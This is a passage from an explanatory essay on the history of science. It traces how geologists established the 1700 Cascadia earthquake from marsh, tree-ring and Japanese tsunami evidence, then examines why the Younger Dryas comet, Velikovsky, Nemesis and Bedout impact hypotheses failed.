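Here M is the magnitude, T is the age of the descending plate in millions of years, and V is the speed of convergence in centimetres a year. Young, fast plates have the largest earthquakes. For Cascadia, with T about 12.5 and V about 3.5,

M = 7.96 − 0.11 + 0.47 ≈ 8.3

with an uncertainty of about 0.5. Cascadia also had a shallow trench, a gently sloping fault and a smooth descending plate, as zones with great earthquakes tend to have.

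Heaton and Kanamori also interpreted the silence differently. Part of the San Andreas fault in California creeps steadily and has many small earthquakes, while the parts that broke in the great earthquakes of 1857 and 1906 are now almost silent. Subduction zones that slip smoothly also have many small earthquakes, so if Cascadia was slipping smoothly, its silence would make it unique among them.

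They concluded only that the possibility of a great earthquake deserved more study. They were right to be cautious, because the formula has not held up well. In their comparison, the largest earthquake was magnitude 7.9 for Sumatra and 8.2 for north-eastern Japan, but Sumatra had an earthquake of about magnitude 9 in 2004, and north-eastern Japan had one in 2011. The formula relied on the assumption that the largest earthquake in a short record was the largest possible, and the same assumption had made Cascadia seem safe.

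### Drowned marshes

Brian Atwater of the Geological Survey looked for traces of past earthquakes in the estuaries of Washington. While a subduction fault is locked, the edge of the continent bends and part of it bulges upwards. When the fault slips, the edge springs seaward and a strip of land behind it drops. This happened in 1964 at Portage, Alaska, where the ground sank about 2.4 metres, partly because loose sediment settled. The tides then buried 18 square kilometres of lowland in silt.

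In *Evidence for great Holocene earthquakes along the outer coast of Washington state*, Atwater (1987) reported that mud had buried well-vegetated lowlands at least six times in 7,000 years. At Willapa Bay, layers of marsh peat alternate with tidal mud. The mud just above the peat contains the underground stems of seaside arrowgrass, which dominates there only on ground 0.5 to 2 metres lower than a high marsh. The boundary between each peat layer and the mud above it is sharp, so the land sank quickly. The mud then changes gradually into the peat above it, as it would if a marsh slowly grew back.

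Atwater considered several other explanations:

- Floods and storms add sediment to a marsh, so they should raise it.
- Soft ground can settle when it shakes, but the mud also covers peat that rests on firm, much older deposits.
- The sea rose slowly enough for a marsh to keep pace, which would have left one thick bed of peat, like those around Puget Sound.

Sheets of sand lie directly on at least three of the buried surfaces. One runs three kilometres up a valley and becomes thinner and finer inland, which is the pattern a wave from the bay would leave. A storm or a tsunami from across the Pacific could also carry sand inland, but it would arrive just as the land sank only by coincidence.

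Sudden sinking also explained why the coast had risen more slowly over the long term than modern measurements implied. Tide gauges and surveys showed the coast rising by 2 to 3 millimetres a year, which would add up to at least 200 metres in 100,000 years, but old shorelines had risen by less than 50 metres in that time. Earthquakes that repeatedly dropped the coast would cancel most of the rise.

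Dead trees stand in some of the same tidal marshes. The Burke Museum's *The Big One* describes how Atwater recognised these "ghost forests" from similar ones in Alaska, where salt water had killed the trees after the land dropped in 1964.

### The council of 1987

In April 1987 a federal advisory council on earthquake prediction met in Seattle to assess the evidence. The group was divided, according to *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Shearer, 1988). James Savage of the Geological Survey presented measurements showing that the land was being squeezed in roughly the direction of convergence by about one part in ten million a year, or a centimetre over every 100 kilometres. Davis and his co-authors had distrusted earlier measurements near Seattle, partly because the lines there had lengthened until 1975, but Savage's group had now found a similar pattern on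 the Olympic Peninsula and Vancouver Island.

Charles Sammis replied that the plate was so young and so well insulated by sediment that it might slide without sticking. Other speakers noted that the coast lacked the recent raised shorelines that great earthquakes leave elsewhere.

Five members of the council had visited the marshes with Atwater the day before. None of them dismissed the earthquakes, and John Davies thought the burden of proof now lay with those who did. Of the six other members whose opinions appear in the minutes, only James Dieterich leaned clearly towards earthquakes. Kanamori was undecided. Members who already found the idea plausible may have been keener to make the trip, but buried marshes are also easier to judge in the field than in a lecture.

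Even sympathetic members expected smaller earthquakes than geologists now infer. Wayne Thatcher favoured a series of earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5, and the chairman, Lynn Sykes, thought the chance of a magnitude 9 was remote.

### Mud on the sea floor

The council also heard about turbidites, the beds of sand and mud that underwater avalanches leave on the deep sea floor. LaVerne Kulm of Oregon State University said that turbidites formed off the Northwest about every 400 years, but that nobody had grounds for using them to date great earthquakes. John Filson pointed out that sediment might pile up and collapse at fairly regular intervals without any shaking.

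In 1990 the Canadian geologist John Adams tested this using several underwater channels that join off the coast of Washington. If avalanches had run down two of the channels at different times, 13 in each, the channel below the junction should contain up to 26 beds. Adams found about 13 beds laid down since an ash fall some 7,700 years ago, both above and below the junction. The avalanches had apparently started together, as they would in a large earthquake. His count gives an average of about 590 years between avalanches.

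Chris Goldfinger and his colleagues extended the record in 2012, inferring 19 earthquakes along most or all of the zone in 10,000 years and 22 smaller ones confined to its southern part. Atwater and others objected in 2014 that older, neglected cores showed larger differences between the channels than Adams's test allowed for. They also doubted that anyone could match individual beds over long distances reliably enough to estimate each earthquake's size. The dispute matters most in the south, because the average interval between the largest earthquakes agrees fairly well with the coastal evidence.

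### A tsunami without an earthquake

By the mid-1990s, radiocarbon dates showed that land along much of the coast had last dropped about 300 years ago. The dates could not show whether the cause was one magnitude 9 earthquake or several of magnitude 8 within a decade or two. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.

The evidence came from Japan, where officials and merchants had kept written records for centuries. In *Time and size of a giant earthquake in Cascadia*, Satake, Shimazaki and colleagues (1996) collected accounts of strange waves on 27 and 28 January 1700 at five places along about 1,000 kilometres of coast. The waves damaged 20 houses at Miyako, flooded rice paddies at Otsuchi and entered a storehouse at Tanabe. The team estimated that they were 2 to 3 metres high. The USGS page on the event, *M 9.0*, reports that the village headman at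 Miho told people to flee to higher ground but was puzzled because nobody had felt an earthquake.

A storm was an unlikely cause because typhoons reach Japan mainly from August to October, the weather in central Japan was sunny or cloudy, and the water rose by similar amounts over a very long distance. Japanese records mention no local earthquake, so the team compared possible sources around the Pacific.

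| Source | Magnitude needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South America | 9.0–9.1 | Written records include other great earthquakes of the period but none on this date |
| Alaska or the Aleutians | 9.3–9.4 | No known trace of such an earthquake in 1700 |
| Kamchatka | 8.8–8.9 | No known trace, and the waves should have shrunk southwards along Japan, as they did in 1952 |
| Cascadia | About 9 | Drowned land and tsunami sand of the right age |

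The oldest written account of an earthquake in Kamchatka dates from 1737, so the lack of an earlier record is weak evidence against an earthquake there. The pattern of wave heights is better evidence.

The first waves reached Japan around midnight at the end of 27 January, which was 15:00 Greenwich time. A tsunami takes about ten hours to cross the Pacific from Cascadia, so the earthquake happened at about 05:00 Greenwich time, or 21:00 on 26 January on the American coast.

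The team estimated the earthquake's size from the height of the waves in Japan. In their computer model, a magnitude 8 earthquake in Cascadia produced a tsunami of 0.3 metres in Japan, while a magnitude 9 along the whole zone produced one of about 2 metres. The magnitude 8 result is consistent with a tsunami that crossed the Pacific in the other direction in 1994, when an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 near Japan sent waves of 0.3 metres or less to the west coast of the United States.

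### The last ring

The Japanese date could be tested in the ghost forests, because a tree that salt water killed in January 1700 should have grown its last ring in the summer of 1699. David Yamaguchi, a tree-ring specialist at the University of Washington, had already shown that cedars on the coast died after 1690, and precise radiocarbon dating had narrowed the earthquake to between 1695 and 1710. To get an exact year, he and Atwater dug up the roots of a dozen stumps between the Copalis and Columbia rivers. Six gave no clear answer. The University of Washington reported that the last ring in the other six was from 1699.

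This was a severe test because, if the Japanese waves were unrelated to the trees' deaths, the trees could have died in any of about fifteen winters between 1695 and 1710. A match with the winter of the tsunami was therefore about fifteen times as likely if Cascadia had caused the tsunami as if it had not. Surviving trees gave further support. *Tree-ring evidence for an A.D. 1700 Cascadia earthquake* (1997) describes sudden changes in their growth between the 1699 and 1700 growing seasons, along about 100 kilometres of coast.

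The Japanese documents have also held up when checked. A 1943 book described a rice ship that could not enter harbour because of the waves and was then wrecked in a storm, but it gave no source. In 2002 Kenji Satake traced the account to a family that had recorded 131 shipwrecks, according to the University of Washington.

The date of the earthquake is very secure, but tree rings cannot show how much of the fault broke. The tsunami still suggests a magnitude of about 9, but the seismologist Diego Melgar calculated in 2021 that a break perhaps 400 kilometres long, with a magnitude of 8.7 or more, could have sent the same waves to Japan. In that case, smaller earthquakes at nearly the same time would have lowered the rest of the coast. A single break along the whole zone is therefore only the simplest explanation.

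### What people on the coast remembered

People lived along the coast in 1700, and their descendants told stories of earthquakes and floods. In 1868 James Swan published an account from a Makah chief at Cape Flattery, in the north-western corner of Washington. The chief said the sea had drained from Neah Bay, then returned without breakers and covered the land, leaving canoes in the trees and carrying some families far to the north.

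Heaton and his colleague Parke Snavely drew attention to this account in 1985. They thought the retreat and return of the water resembled a tsunami, but saw serious difficulties. In the account, the water took four days to fall and four to settle again, became warm, and submerged a cape more than 400 metres high. The account also did not mention shaking. Atwater judged in 1987 that such traditions were too ambiguous to show whether great earthquakes had occurred.

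That was fair for a story without a date, but other traditions matched the later findings more closely. Satake and his colleagues noted that Native American accounts described an earthquake on a winter night, which agreed with their calculation. The accounts could not have dated the earthquake by themselves, but they might have prompted geologists to search the marshes sooner.

### From past traces to a forecast

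In south-western Washington, the earthquake of 1700 was the latest of seven in 3,500 years, according to the University of Washington's *Geologists review history of huge Cascadia earthquakes* (1999). That is one every 500 years on average. If the earthquakes are random in time, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average interval. For 50 years,

P = 1 − e^(−50/500) ≈ 0.095

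or about 10 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many earthquakes geologists have found. In 1987 William Ellsworth, a member of the council, guessed at an interval of about 1,000 years, which would give only 5 per cent.

Earthquakes on a locked fault are probably not random, because strain takes time to build up. But this makes little difference to the chance of an earthquake at present. If the intervals follow a bell curve with an average of 500 years and a standard deviation of 150, the chance for the next 50 years is about 9 per cent, given that about 327 years have passed since 1700. It would rise well above the chance for random earthquakes only as the gap approached and passed 500 years.

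Current estimates are similar. The Seismological Society of America's *New Ground Motion Simulations Inform Seismic Hazard Estimates for Cascadia Megathrust Earthquakes* (2026) gives an interval of roughly 500 years between earthquakes along the whole zone and a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, which officials usually quote for the next 50 years. Oregon's emergency managers have also quoted 37 per cent for an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.1 somewhere on the zone, but that figure relies on the disputed turbidites from the south.

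There is now a much better answer to the old question of whether the plates slip smoothly past each other. Schmidt (2026), in *The Distribution of Interseismic Locking on the Cascadia Subduction Zone*, combined measurements from land and the sea floor and found a high probability of strong locking offshore, with little locking below a depth of 20 kilometres. The details still depend on the model's starting assumptions. If the plates have been fully locked since 1700, they have stored 10 to 13 metres of slip.

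Researchers are also looking for traces closer to the fault. On 1 December, Nava (2026) announced in *New research reveals how mega-earthquakes alter the seafloor in the Pacific Northwest* that researchers had identified distinctive signs of recent earthquake deformation on the sea floor. These signs might eventually provide a check on the turbidites.

### Building for an earthquake nobody had recorded

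Officials began to act before anyone knew the date or size of the last earthquake. The 1994 edition of the Uniform Building Code, a model code used across the western United States, moved western Oregon and south-western Washington into a higher seismic zone. This raised the standard ground-shaking factor for new buildings there from 0.2 to 0.3. In 1995 Oregon restricted new schools, hospitals and fire stations in areas that a tsunami could flood, and federal and state agencies soon began a joint programme of tsunami mapping and evacuation planning.

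The evidence then consisted mainly of drowned marshes, sand sheets, measurements of strain and comparisons with other subduction zones. The date from Japanese records came two years after the code, and the tree-ring test came a year after that. Geologists still disagreed about whether the earthquakes reached magnitude 8 or 9, but either would justify stronger buildings, and making a new building strong costs far less than strengthening it later. Good evidence that great earthquakes recur was therefore enough to justify the code, even without a settled account of the last one.

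Precautions have grown unevenly since. In 2016 a school in Westport, Washington, opened with a rooftop tsunami refuge, the first of its kind in the United States, and national engineering standards added a chapter on tsunami loads. But Oregon repealed its building restrictions in 2019, after coastal towns complained that they hindered development. Stricter codes also do little for the many older buildings.

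Some official lines on the map may also be too close to the sea. Earlier tsunami models usually assumed that the fault slips by the same amount everywhere, but in real earthquakes the slip varies from place to place. Koshimura (2026), in *Comparisons of tsunami inundation for homogeneous and heterogeneous earthquake sources*, reports 200 simulations that include this variation. At the three sites studied, the area with at least a 1-in-2,475 chance of flooding each year, or about 2 per cent in 50 years, extended farther inland than both the official evacuation lines and the engineers' tsunami design zone.

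## Which catastrophist hypotheses failed, and why?

The drowned marshes, tree rings and Japanese records agreed about the Cascadia earthquake, though they could easily have disagreed. Many other catastrophic hypotheses have done worse when tested. The best documented of these is the claim that a comet struck or exploded over North America about 12,900 years ago. It began much as the end-Cretaceous hypothesis had, with a thin layer of sediment that seemed to contain unusually high levels of iridium, remains of extinct animals below it and no known crater. Its lead author worked at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, where the Alvarez team had measured the clay from Gubbio.

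### A comet at the end of the Ice Age

As the last Ice Age was ending, the Northern Hemisphere suddenly turned cold again. This cold spell, the Younger Dryas, lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. The usual explanation is that water from melting ice sheets weakened the currents that carry heat into the North Atlantic. At least 35 genera of mammals, including mammoths, horses and camels, also vanished from North America around the end of the Ice Age, and the Clovis people stopped making their distinctive stone spear points.

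Firestone, West and colleagues proposed in *Evidence for an extraterrestrial impact 12,900 years ago* (2007) that one event had contributed to all of this. In their account, pieces of a comet exploded over northern North America, and some may have hit the ice sheet. The heat started fires across the continent, and the damaged ice sheet released meltwater and icebergs that kept the North Atlantic cold for about 1,000 years. Many of the surviving animals then starved.

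At about 50 Clovis-age sites, geologists had found a dark, carbon-rich layer, often called the black mat. Clovis tools and the bones of the extinct animals lie below it but not in or above it. The team sampled ten sites of about this age and fifteen of the Carolina Bays, oval hollows on the Atlantic coastal plain. They reported a layer about three centimetres thick, directly under the mat where there was one, that contained magnetic grains, tiny magnetic spheres, charcoal, soot, balls of carbon, glassy carbon with nanodiamonds, and cage-shaped carbon molecules holding helium from space. Iridium in the magnetic grains reached 117 parts per billion, and the team detected none above or below the layer and the mat. The sites ranged from old lake beds to glacial gravels, and the team argued that no ordinary process would leave the same mixture in all of them.

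The paper acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. The iridium readings for whole sediment were close to the detection limit, with uncertainties of 50 to 90 per cent, and when the team retested nine iridium-rich samples, four had no measurable iridium. The spheres contained far more titanium than meteorites do. Modern forest fires had produced the same balls of carbon. Damage across a continent would take about 10 million megatons, a tenth of the estimate for the end-Cretaceous asteroid, and a comet that large normally leaves an obvious crater. The team suggested that the comet had broken up first, or that two kilometres of ice had shielded the ground, and that the titanium came from an unusual source rock or "a new and unknown type of impactor". Any of these explanations might be true, but accepting them all left few observations that could count against the hypothesis.

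The cooling was also a poor reason to look for a comet. Firestone and colleagues acknowledged that similar coolings had happened often in the previous 80,000 years, and RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, objected that an impact would not explain the others. The extinctions were a better reason, since none of the earlier coolings had killed so many large animals. But people had not been hunting in North America during those coolings, so hunting could also explain the difference.

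### Could other laboratories find the markers?

Surovell, Holliday and colleagues (2009), in *An independent evaluation of the Younger Dryas extraterrestrial impact hypothesis*, measured magnetic grains and spheres at seven sites of the right age, including two that Firestone's team had used. They could not reproduce any of the original results. Paquay, Goderis and colleagues (2009), in *Absence of geochemical evidence for an impact event*, looked for iridium and related metals at North American sites and one in Belgium, where Firestone's team had reported its highest iridium reading, and found no extraterrestrial excess.

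Supporters replied that Surovell had skipped steps in the method. Malcolm LeCompte and his colleagues returned to the two shared sites and a third, and found at least as many spheres as Firestone had, concentrated in sediment about 13,000 years old. LeCompte said the spheres were consistent with an impact but did not prove one, according to the University of Oregon's *Challengers to Clovis-age impact theory missed key protocols, new study finds*.

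The trouble was partly that nobody had fixed what counted as a sphere. *A Blind Test of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (Holliday, Surovell and Johnson, 2016) compared two sets of instructions that Allen West, one of the original authors, had given Surovell. The 2007 version used the published photographs of typical spheres. The January 2010 version, which came after Surovell's study was published, included rough particles and teardrop-shaped grains. Two people following different versions could get very different counts from the same sediment sample.

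The two sides had already agreed on a fairer test. In 2007 Vance Holliday, a sceptic, met two of Firestone's co-authors, James and Douglas Kennett, at Lubbock Lake in Texas, where the layers closely resemble those at one of the original Clovis sites. They took six samples through the critical level, labelled them with random numbers, and sent half of each to Surovell and half to James Kennett. Walter Alvarez, of the end-Cretaceous team, served as intermediary and compared Kennett's results with the dates.

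Surovell found very few spheres at any level. Kennett's laboratory also found few, except in the top sample, which had 100 to 10,000 times as many as the others and a huge peak in nanodiamonds. That sample was no more than 11,500 years old, at least 1,300 years too young for the proposed impact. Kennett never published the results, but the site is on public land and the data were public under the terms of its permit.

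Supporters objected that the samples were too thick and might have diluted a thin layer. Holliday and his co-authors answered that the supporters' own papers had used samples 8 to 30 centimetres thick, while the sample at the critical level was 6 centimetres thick. The dating is weaker, because the dates come from matching layers 15 to 75 metres away. The result is still damaging because Kennett's own laboratory had found two of the main markers together at a level where the hypothesis places no impact, though missing the peak at one site could be bad luck.

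The nanodiamonds had looked like stronger evidence than the spheres. In 2009 Kennett's group reported lonsdaleite, a hexagonal form of diamond, from a site in California. Skeptical Science's *Catching up with the Younger Dryas* describes it as known only from meteorites and impact craters. Researchers identify such tiny crystals by passing an electron beam through them, which produces a pattern that depends on the spacing of the atoms. The physicist Tyrone Daulton and his colleagues examined similar material in 2010 and concluded that the supposed lonsdaleite was clumps of graphene and graphane, thin sheets of carbon whose pattern is easily mistaken for lonsdaleite's. At Bull Creek in Oklahoma, another team found nanodiamonds near the Younger Dryas level but also in sediment less than 3,000 years old, and later researchers could not reproduce those results.

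By 2011 the critics thought the hypothesis had failed. In *The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis: A requiem*, Pinter, Scott and colleagues (2011) reviewed twelve original lines of evidence. They judged that seven had proved impossible to reproduce and that the rest had ordinary explanations.

### Were the layers the same age?

Debris from one impact must be the same age everywhere. In 2014 the archaeologist David Meltzer and three colleagues checked the dating of 29 sites that supporters had cited. According to SMU's *Comet theory false; doesn't explain cold snap*, three sites had no numerical dates, and only three of the other 26 dated to the start of the Younger Dryas. At Gainey in Michigan, where the 2007 paper reported the most magnetic spheres, direct dating showed the material was from after the sixteenth century. At Wally's Beach in Alberta, the markers came from inside a horse's skull,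 but the radiocarbon date came from a musk ox.

Undated layers might still be the right age, so Meltzer's count does not show that the layers at 26 of the sites are the wrong age. Cases like Gainey are stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because the same markers turned up in sediment of a very different age.

Kennett and his colleagues replied in 2015 with a statistical analysis of 23 sites, whose dates they found consistent with a single event between 12,835 and 12,735 years ago. But this is weak evidence where the dates are imprecise, because such dates are consistent with a wide range of ages. The estimate for Barber Creek in North Carolina, for example, was 12,865 years ago, give or take 535 years. *Timing and structure of the Younger Dryas event* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a simulation in which samples from a single moment were extremely unlikely to give the spread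 of dates that Kennett's group had used. Supporters assigned nine further sites, which lacked good dates, to the impact partly because they contained the markers. That reasoning is circular, because the age of the markers was in dispute.

Sparse sampling also made it hard to rule out coincidence. Holliday, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*, point out that nobody had taken closely spaced samples through thousands of years of continuous sediment to see how often the full set of markers occurs. If a team takes five samples at a site, one of them from the boundary, and measures ten markers that vary at random, on average two of the ten will peak at the boundary by chance. At Gubbio, geologists could rule out a chance peak because they had a long record of iridium on both sides of the clay.

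### Platinum in the ice

The best evidence for the hypothesis came from outside the original group. In 2013 Michail Petaev and his colleagues at Harvard found a sharp rise in platinum in a Greenland ice core, close to the start of the Younger Dryas. Platinum, like iridium, can point to a meteorite, and ice layers are much easier to date than soil. *Widespread platinum anomaly documented at the Younger Dryas onset* (Moore, West and colleagues, 2017) then reported platinum peaks at 11 archaeological sites across North America.

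The dates are a problem for the impact hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues used cave deposits to date the start of the cooling to 12,870 years ago, give or take 30, and put the platinum at about 12,820. The hemisphere had therefore probably been cooling for decades when the platinum fell. Platinum levels also stayed high for about 20 years, a long time for dust from a single explosion. Petaev himself later co-authored the 2023 refutation with Holliday, and a 2025 study proposed that the platinum came from an eruption in Iceland.

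*Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset* (Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues, 2026) places the platinum 50 years before the cooling, whereas Cheng's dates imply that it came afterwards. If the platinum did come first, the impact could have caused the cooling. The paper's own measurements, which do not depend on this order, are of two isotopes of osmium in 31 samples from a flooded sinkhole in Florida. The ratio of osmium-187 to osmium-188 is high in most continental rock and low in both meteorites and material from the Earth's mantle. It fell from 0.72 to 0.51 at the start of the Younger Dryas, so material from space or from a volcano had arrived.

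The other metals helped to distinguish meteorite dust from volcanic gas. Meteorite dust should raise iridium, platinum and related metals together, but in Florida osmium and rhenium rose far more than the rest, as they do in volcanic gas. Similar dips appear at other levels there and at two sites in Texas, and several large impacts on one continent within a few thousand years would be extremely unlikely. This is good evidence against a comet but weaker evidence that eruptions caused the cooling. The lowest ratio in Florida, 0.39, came from ten centimetres below the boundary, before the cooling began. The team also accepts that eruptions cannot explain why the cold lasted more than 1,000 years.

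### The crater under Hiawatha Glacier

For a few years, supporters of the comet hypothesis even had a candidate crater. In 2018 a team using radar reported a bowl 31 kilometres wide under Hiawatha Glacier in north-west Greenland, and found shocked quartz in sand washed out from beneath the ice. Nobody could date the bowl, but its discoverers thought it might be geologically young. Supporters of the hypothesis, including Pino and colleagues (2019) in *Sedimentary record from Patagonia, southern Chile supports cosmic-impact triggering of biomass burning*, quickly raised the possibility that the comet had made it.

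In 2022 Gavin Kenny of the Swedish Museum of Natural History and his colleagues dated shocked zircon crystals and melted grains from the same outwash and found that the crater was 58 million years old. Hiawatha was too old by a factor of about 4,500, so it failed the dating test that Chicxulub had passed.

### Three retractions

In September 2025 Kennett and his colleagues reported shocked quartz from three of the classic sites, Murray Springs in Arizona, Blackwater Draw in New Mexico and Arlington Canyon in California. This was potentially the group's most important claim, because shocked quartz had settled the origin of so many craters. PLOS One retracted the paper on 11 February 2026. Its *Retraction* (2026) gives two main reasons. The authors had left out some available radiocarbon dates, and those they used ranged from centuries before the Younger Dryas began to centuries after. They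 had also not sampled the whole sediment column, so nobody could tell whether the peak in shocked quartz was higher than the normal background. Eight of the authors disagreed with the decision.

Shocked quartz in young sediment can come from an ancient crater, because the grains are durable enough to survive transport by rivers and wind. At the K–Pg boundary, the grains belong to a layer that thins away from Chicxulub in every direction, which ties them to that impact. A few grains at three sites have no such pattern to link them to an event.

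On the same day, *PLOS One* retracted a second paper from the group, about four sediment cores from Baffin Bay. Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* reports that some of the supposed comet dust was foraminifera, a kind of plankton. In April 2025, *Scientific Reports* had retracted another well-known paper from the group. That 2021 paper claimed that an airburst flattened the Bronze Age city of Tall el-Hammam, near the Dead Sea, about 3,600 years ago, and linked the event to the biblical story of Sodom. Outside researchers had raised concerns about its methods, data and interpretation.

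Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both PLOS One papers, called the problems procedural and said he would have preferred corrections. *Retraction Over Nuisance Disputes*, a post on the supporters' blog Cosmic Tusk, argues that the journal had not accused anyone of inventing data and that arguments about dating are routine in geology. Both points are fair, and a retraction does not refute a hypothesis. But researchers can link a shocked grain to the Younger Dryas only by its date, so a paper that cannot establish the date does not provide evidence for the comet.

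Supporters have also answered the 2023 review at length. In *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*, Sweatman, Powell and colleagues say that scores of papers have confirmed the hypothesis at more than 50 sites on five continents. In *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*, Moore, Powell and colleagues accuse the critics of misdescribing the studies they reject. The number of sites would be strong evidence if separate groups had found the same markers by agreed criteria in well-dated layers, but the same few researchers appear on many of the papers.

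Their latest evidence comes from old ice at the edge of the Greenland ice sheet. Kennett, Mayewski and colleagues (2026), in *Platinum-group elements, shocked quartz, and nanodiamonds in a Greenland ice-margin sequence*, report many of the usual markers together, with the platinum-group metals peaking slightly higher up, a gap they interpret as slow fallout. They concede that meltwater and compression may have disturbed the ice, and that "no single proxy is uniquely diagnostic of impact". Their case therefore depends on finding the markers together, but the Lubbock Lake test had already shown two of them together at the wrong level.

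An object may well have exploded over North America around this time, since small airbursts are fairly common. The 2007 claim was much larger, and as of late 2026 it lacks a crater, accepted shocked quartz, and a securely dated layer that independent laboratories can consistently find across sites.

### Velikovsky's planets

Immanuel Velikovsky, a Russian-born psychoanalyst, had far less physical evidence. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he argued from myths and ancient texts that Jupiter had ejected a comet, which passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC, caused the plagues of Egypt and later settled into orbit as the planet Venus. He claimed that Mars then nearly hit the Earth in the eighth and seventh centuries BC.

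The energy alone makes this impossible. To escape from Jupiter, an object must leave at about 60 kilometres a second, so each kilogram needs

E = ½ × (60,000 m/s)² = 1.8 × 10⁹ joules

or more than a hundred times the energy it takes to vaporise rock. If even a hundredth of this had turned into heat, Venus would have left Jupiter as a cloud of gas. The events should also have left traces. Velikovsky described worldwide hurricanes, floods and falls of debris, but the yearly layers of Greenland's ice run back through 1500 BC with no sign of them. Bristlecone pines that were already more than a thousand years old by then are still growing in California.

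Velikovsky's defenders point out that he correctly predicted that Venus would be hot and that Jupiter would give off radio noise. But he never said how hot Venus would be, and the astronomer Rupert Wildt had already argued in 1940 that carbon dioxide would heat the planet above the boiling point of water. Since both theories predicted heat, finding it was poor evidence for Velikovsky's. His theory did badly when it predicted something that others did not. He expected petroleum gases in the clouds of Venus, but the clouds turned out to be mostly sulphuric acid.

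### A star called Nemesis

The Nemesis hypothesis was reasonable when respected scientists proposed it. In 1984 the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that extinctions over the previous 250 million years had peaked about every 26 million years. To explain this pattern, two teams of astronomers independently suggested that the Sun had a faint companion star on a long, stretched orbit. Each time the star came closest, it would disturb the cloud of comets around the solar system and send a shower of them inwards. Richard Muller, one of the astronomers and a former student of Luis Alvarez, named the star Nemesis.

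The orbit follows from Kepler's law. With the period P in years and the average distance a in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun,

a = P^(2/3) = (26,000,000)^(2/3) ≈ 88,000

or about 1.4 light years. At its farthest, the star would be less than 3 light years away, closer than any known star but the Sun. Astronomers therefore knew where to look. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky in infrared light in 2010, and its data revealed an object 7.4 light years away that is about as cold as ice. A star at less than half that distance would have been hard to miss, and there was none.

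Adrian Melott and Richard Bambach found a different problem with Nemesis in 2010. The gravity of passing stars should keep changing such a wide orbit, so the gaps between comet showers should vary. Using better fossil data, they found that extinctions had followed an almost perfectly regular 27-million-year cycle for about 500 million years, which was too regular for Nemesis to be the cause. Other researchers doubt that there is any cycle at all. The hypothesis fails either way, and it failed quickly because it predicted something that other people could look for.

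### Bedout and the end of the Permian

The largest known extinction came at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. In 2001 the geochemist Luann Becker and her colleagues reported helium from space, trapped in cage-shaped carbon molecules, in rocks of that age from China and Japan. Kenneth Farley of the California Institute of Technology tested the Chinese rock and could not find the helium. In 2004 Becker's team reported a crater about 200 kilometres wide beneath the sea floor off north-western Australia, at a buried rise called Bedout. They interpreted rock from old oil wells there as impact melt and dated it to 250 million years ago, give or take 4.5 million.

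Within months, specialists replied in the same journal that the rock looked like ordinary volcanic debris and contained no convincing shock damage. Paul Renne, whose argon dates later helped to tie the end-Cretaceous extinctions to Chicxulub, found that Becker's argon data did not give a reliable age. Even if the date had been sound, its uncertainty would only have placed the rock within a span of nine million years. In 2005 a geophysical study attributed the rise to stretching of the crust. Most geologists now think huge eruptions in Siberia caused the end-Permian extinction.

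Uniformitarian prejudice cannot explain this rejection, because Renne's co-authors included Michael Rampino, who thinks that impacts caused several extinctions, and two leading experts on craters. Becker and her colleague Robert Poreda later joined Firestone's team, which used their helium-bearing carbon as one of its markers of the Younger Dryas comet.

### The same tests for all five

| Hypothesis | Independent replication | Dating | Diagnostic marker | Prediction |
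|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Cretaceous impact | Yes, including a blind test of the iridium | Impact and extinctions within about 32,000 years | Shocked quartz around the world | Geologists found the expected crater and debris |
| Younger Dryas impact | Mixed for spheres, poor for iridium and nanodiamonds | Secure at few sites | None accepted | The candidate crater was 58 million years old |
| Velikovsky's planets | No measurements to repeat | From myths and ancient texts | None | Venus is hot, as a rival theory also predicted |
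| Nemesis | Disputed for the extinction rhythm | Depends on the disputed rhythm | The star itself | Surveys found no star |
| Bedout | No | Unreliable | None accepted | None confirmed |

The end-Cretaceous hypothesis also had gaps in 1980, but each later discovery made the alternatives less plausible. The Younger Dryas hypothesis became vaguer as people tested it. Its supporters dated the event to 12,900 years ago, plus or minus 100 years, then to 12,800, plus or minus 150, and at one point gave a margin of 300. They also loosened their definition of a sphere, and at various times attributed the event to a comet, a swarm of airbursts or the shock wave from a supernova.

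Hostility from experts would not have distinguished the hypotheses that succeeded from those that failed. Astronomers threatened to boycott Velikovsky's publisher, which gave up the book while it was a bestseller. Bretz, who was right, also faced a room of prepared critics. Critics of the Younger Dryas comet planned a session on "Myths and Misrepresentations" for the Geological Society of America's 2026 meeting, according to *GSA Connects 2026*, while its supporters compare Holliday's review to a debater's trick of burying an opponent in weak arguments. Luis Alvarez was rude to his opponents too, telling a newspaper in 1988 that palaeontologists were "more like stamp collectors" than good scientists.

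Credentials are no better a guide to which hypotheses failed. Velikovsky was an outsider to astronomy, but so was Luis Alvarez to palaeontology and Barringer to geology, and both were right about an impact. Experts also proposed hypotheses that failed. Nemesis came from professional astronomers, Bedout from geochemists writing in *Science*, and the Connecticut valley flood from Dana, an eminent geologist. Firestone's 25 co-authors included both James Kennett, a distinguished marine geologist, and independent consultants.

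## Did outsiders see what specialists missed?

J Harlen Bretz was a tenured glacial geologist at Chicago when he proposed his flood hypothesis, so he is a poor example of an outsider who proved the specialists wrong. Luis Alvarez, a physicist, is a better example, but he learned about the clay at Gubbio from his son Walter, a geologist. The other main figures are also hard to classify as either outsiders or specialists.

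| Person | Training and position | Evidence he brought | How the claim has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bretz | Geologist, university professor | Channels and gravel bars, mapped on foot | Right about the flood |
| Daniel Barringer | Lawyer and mining engineer, owner of the mining rights | Drill holes and melted sandstone | Right about the impact, wrong about the buried iron |
| Luis Alvarez | Physicist, Nobel Prize winner | Iridium, measured in a nuclear laboratory | Right about the impact |
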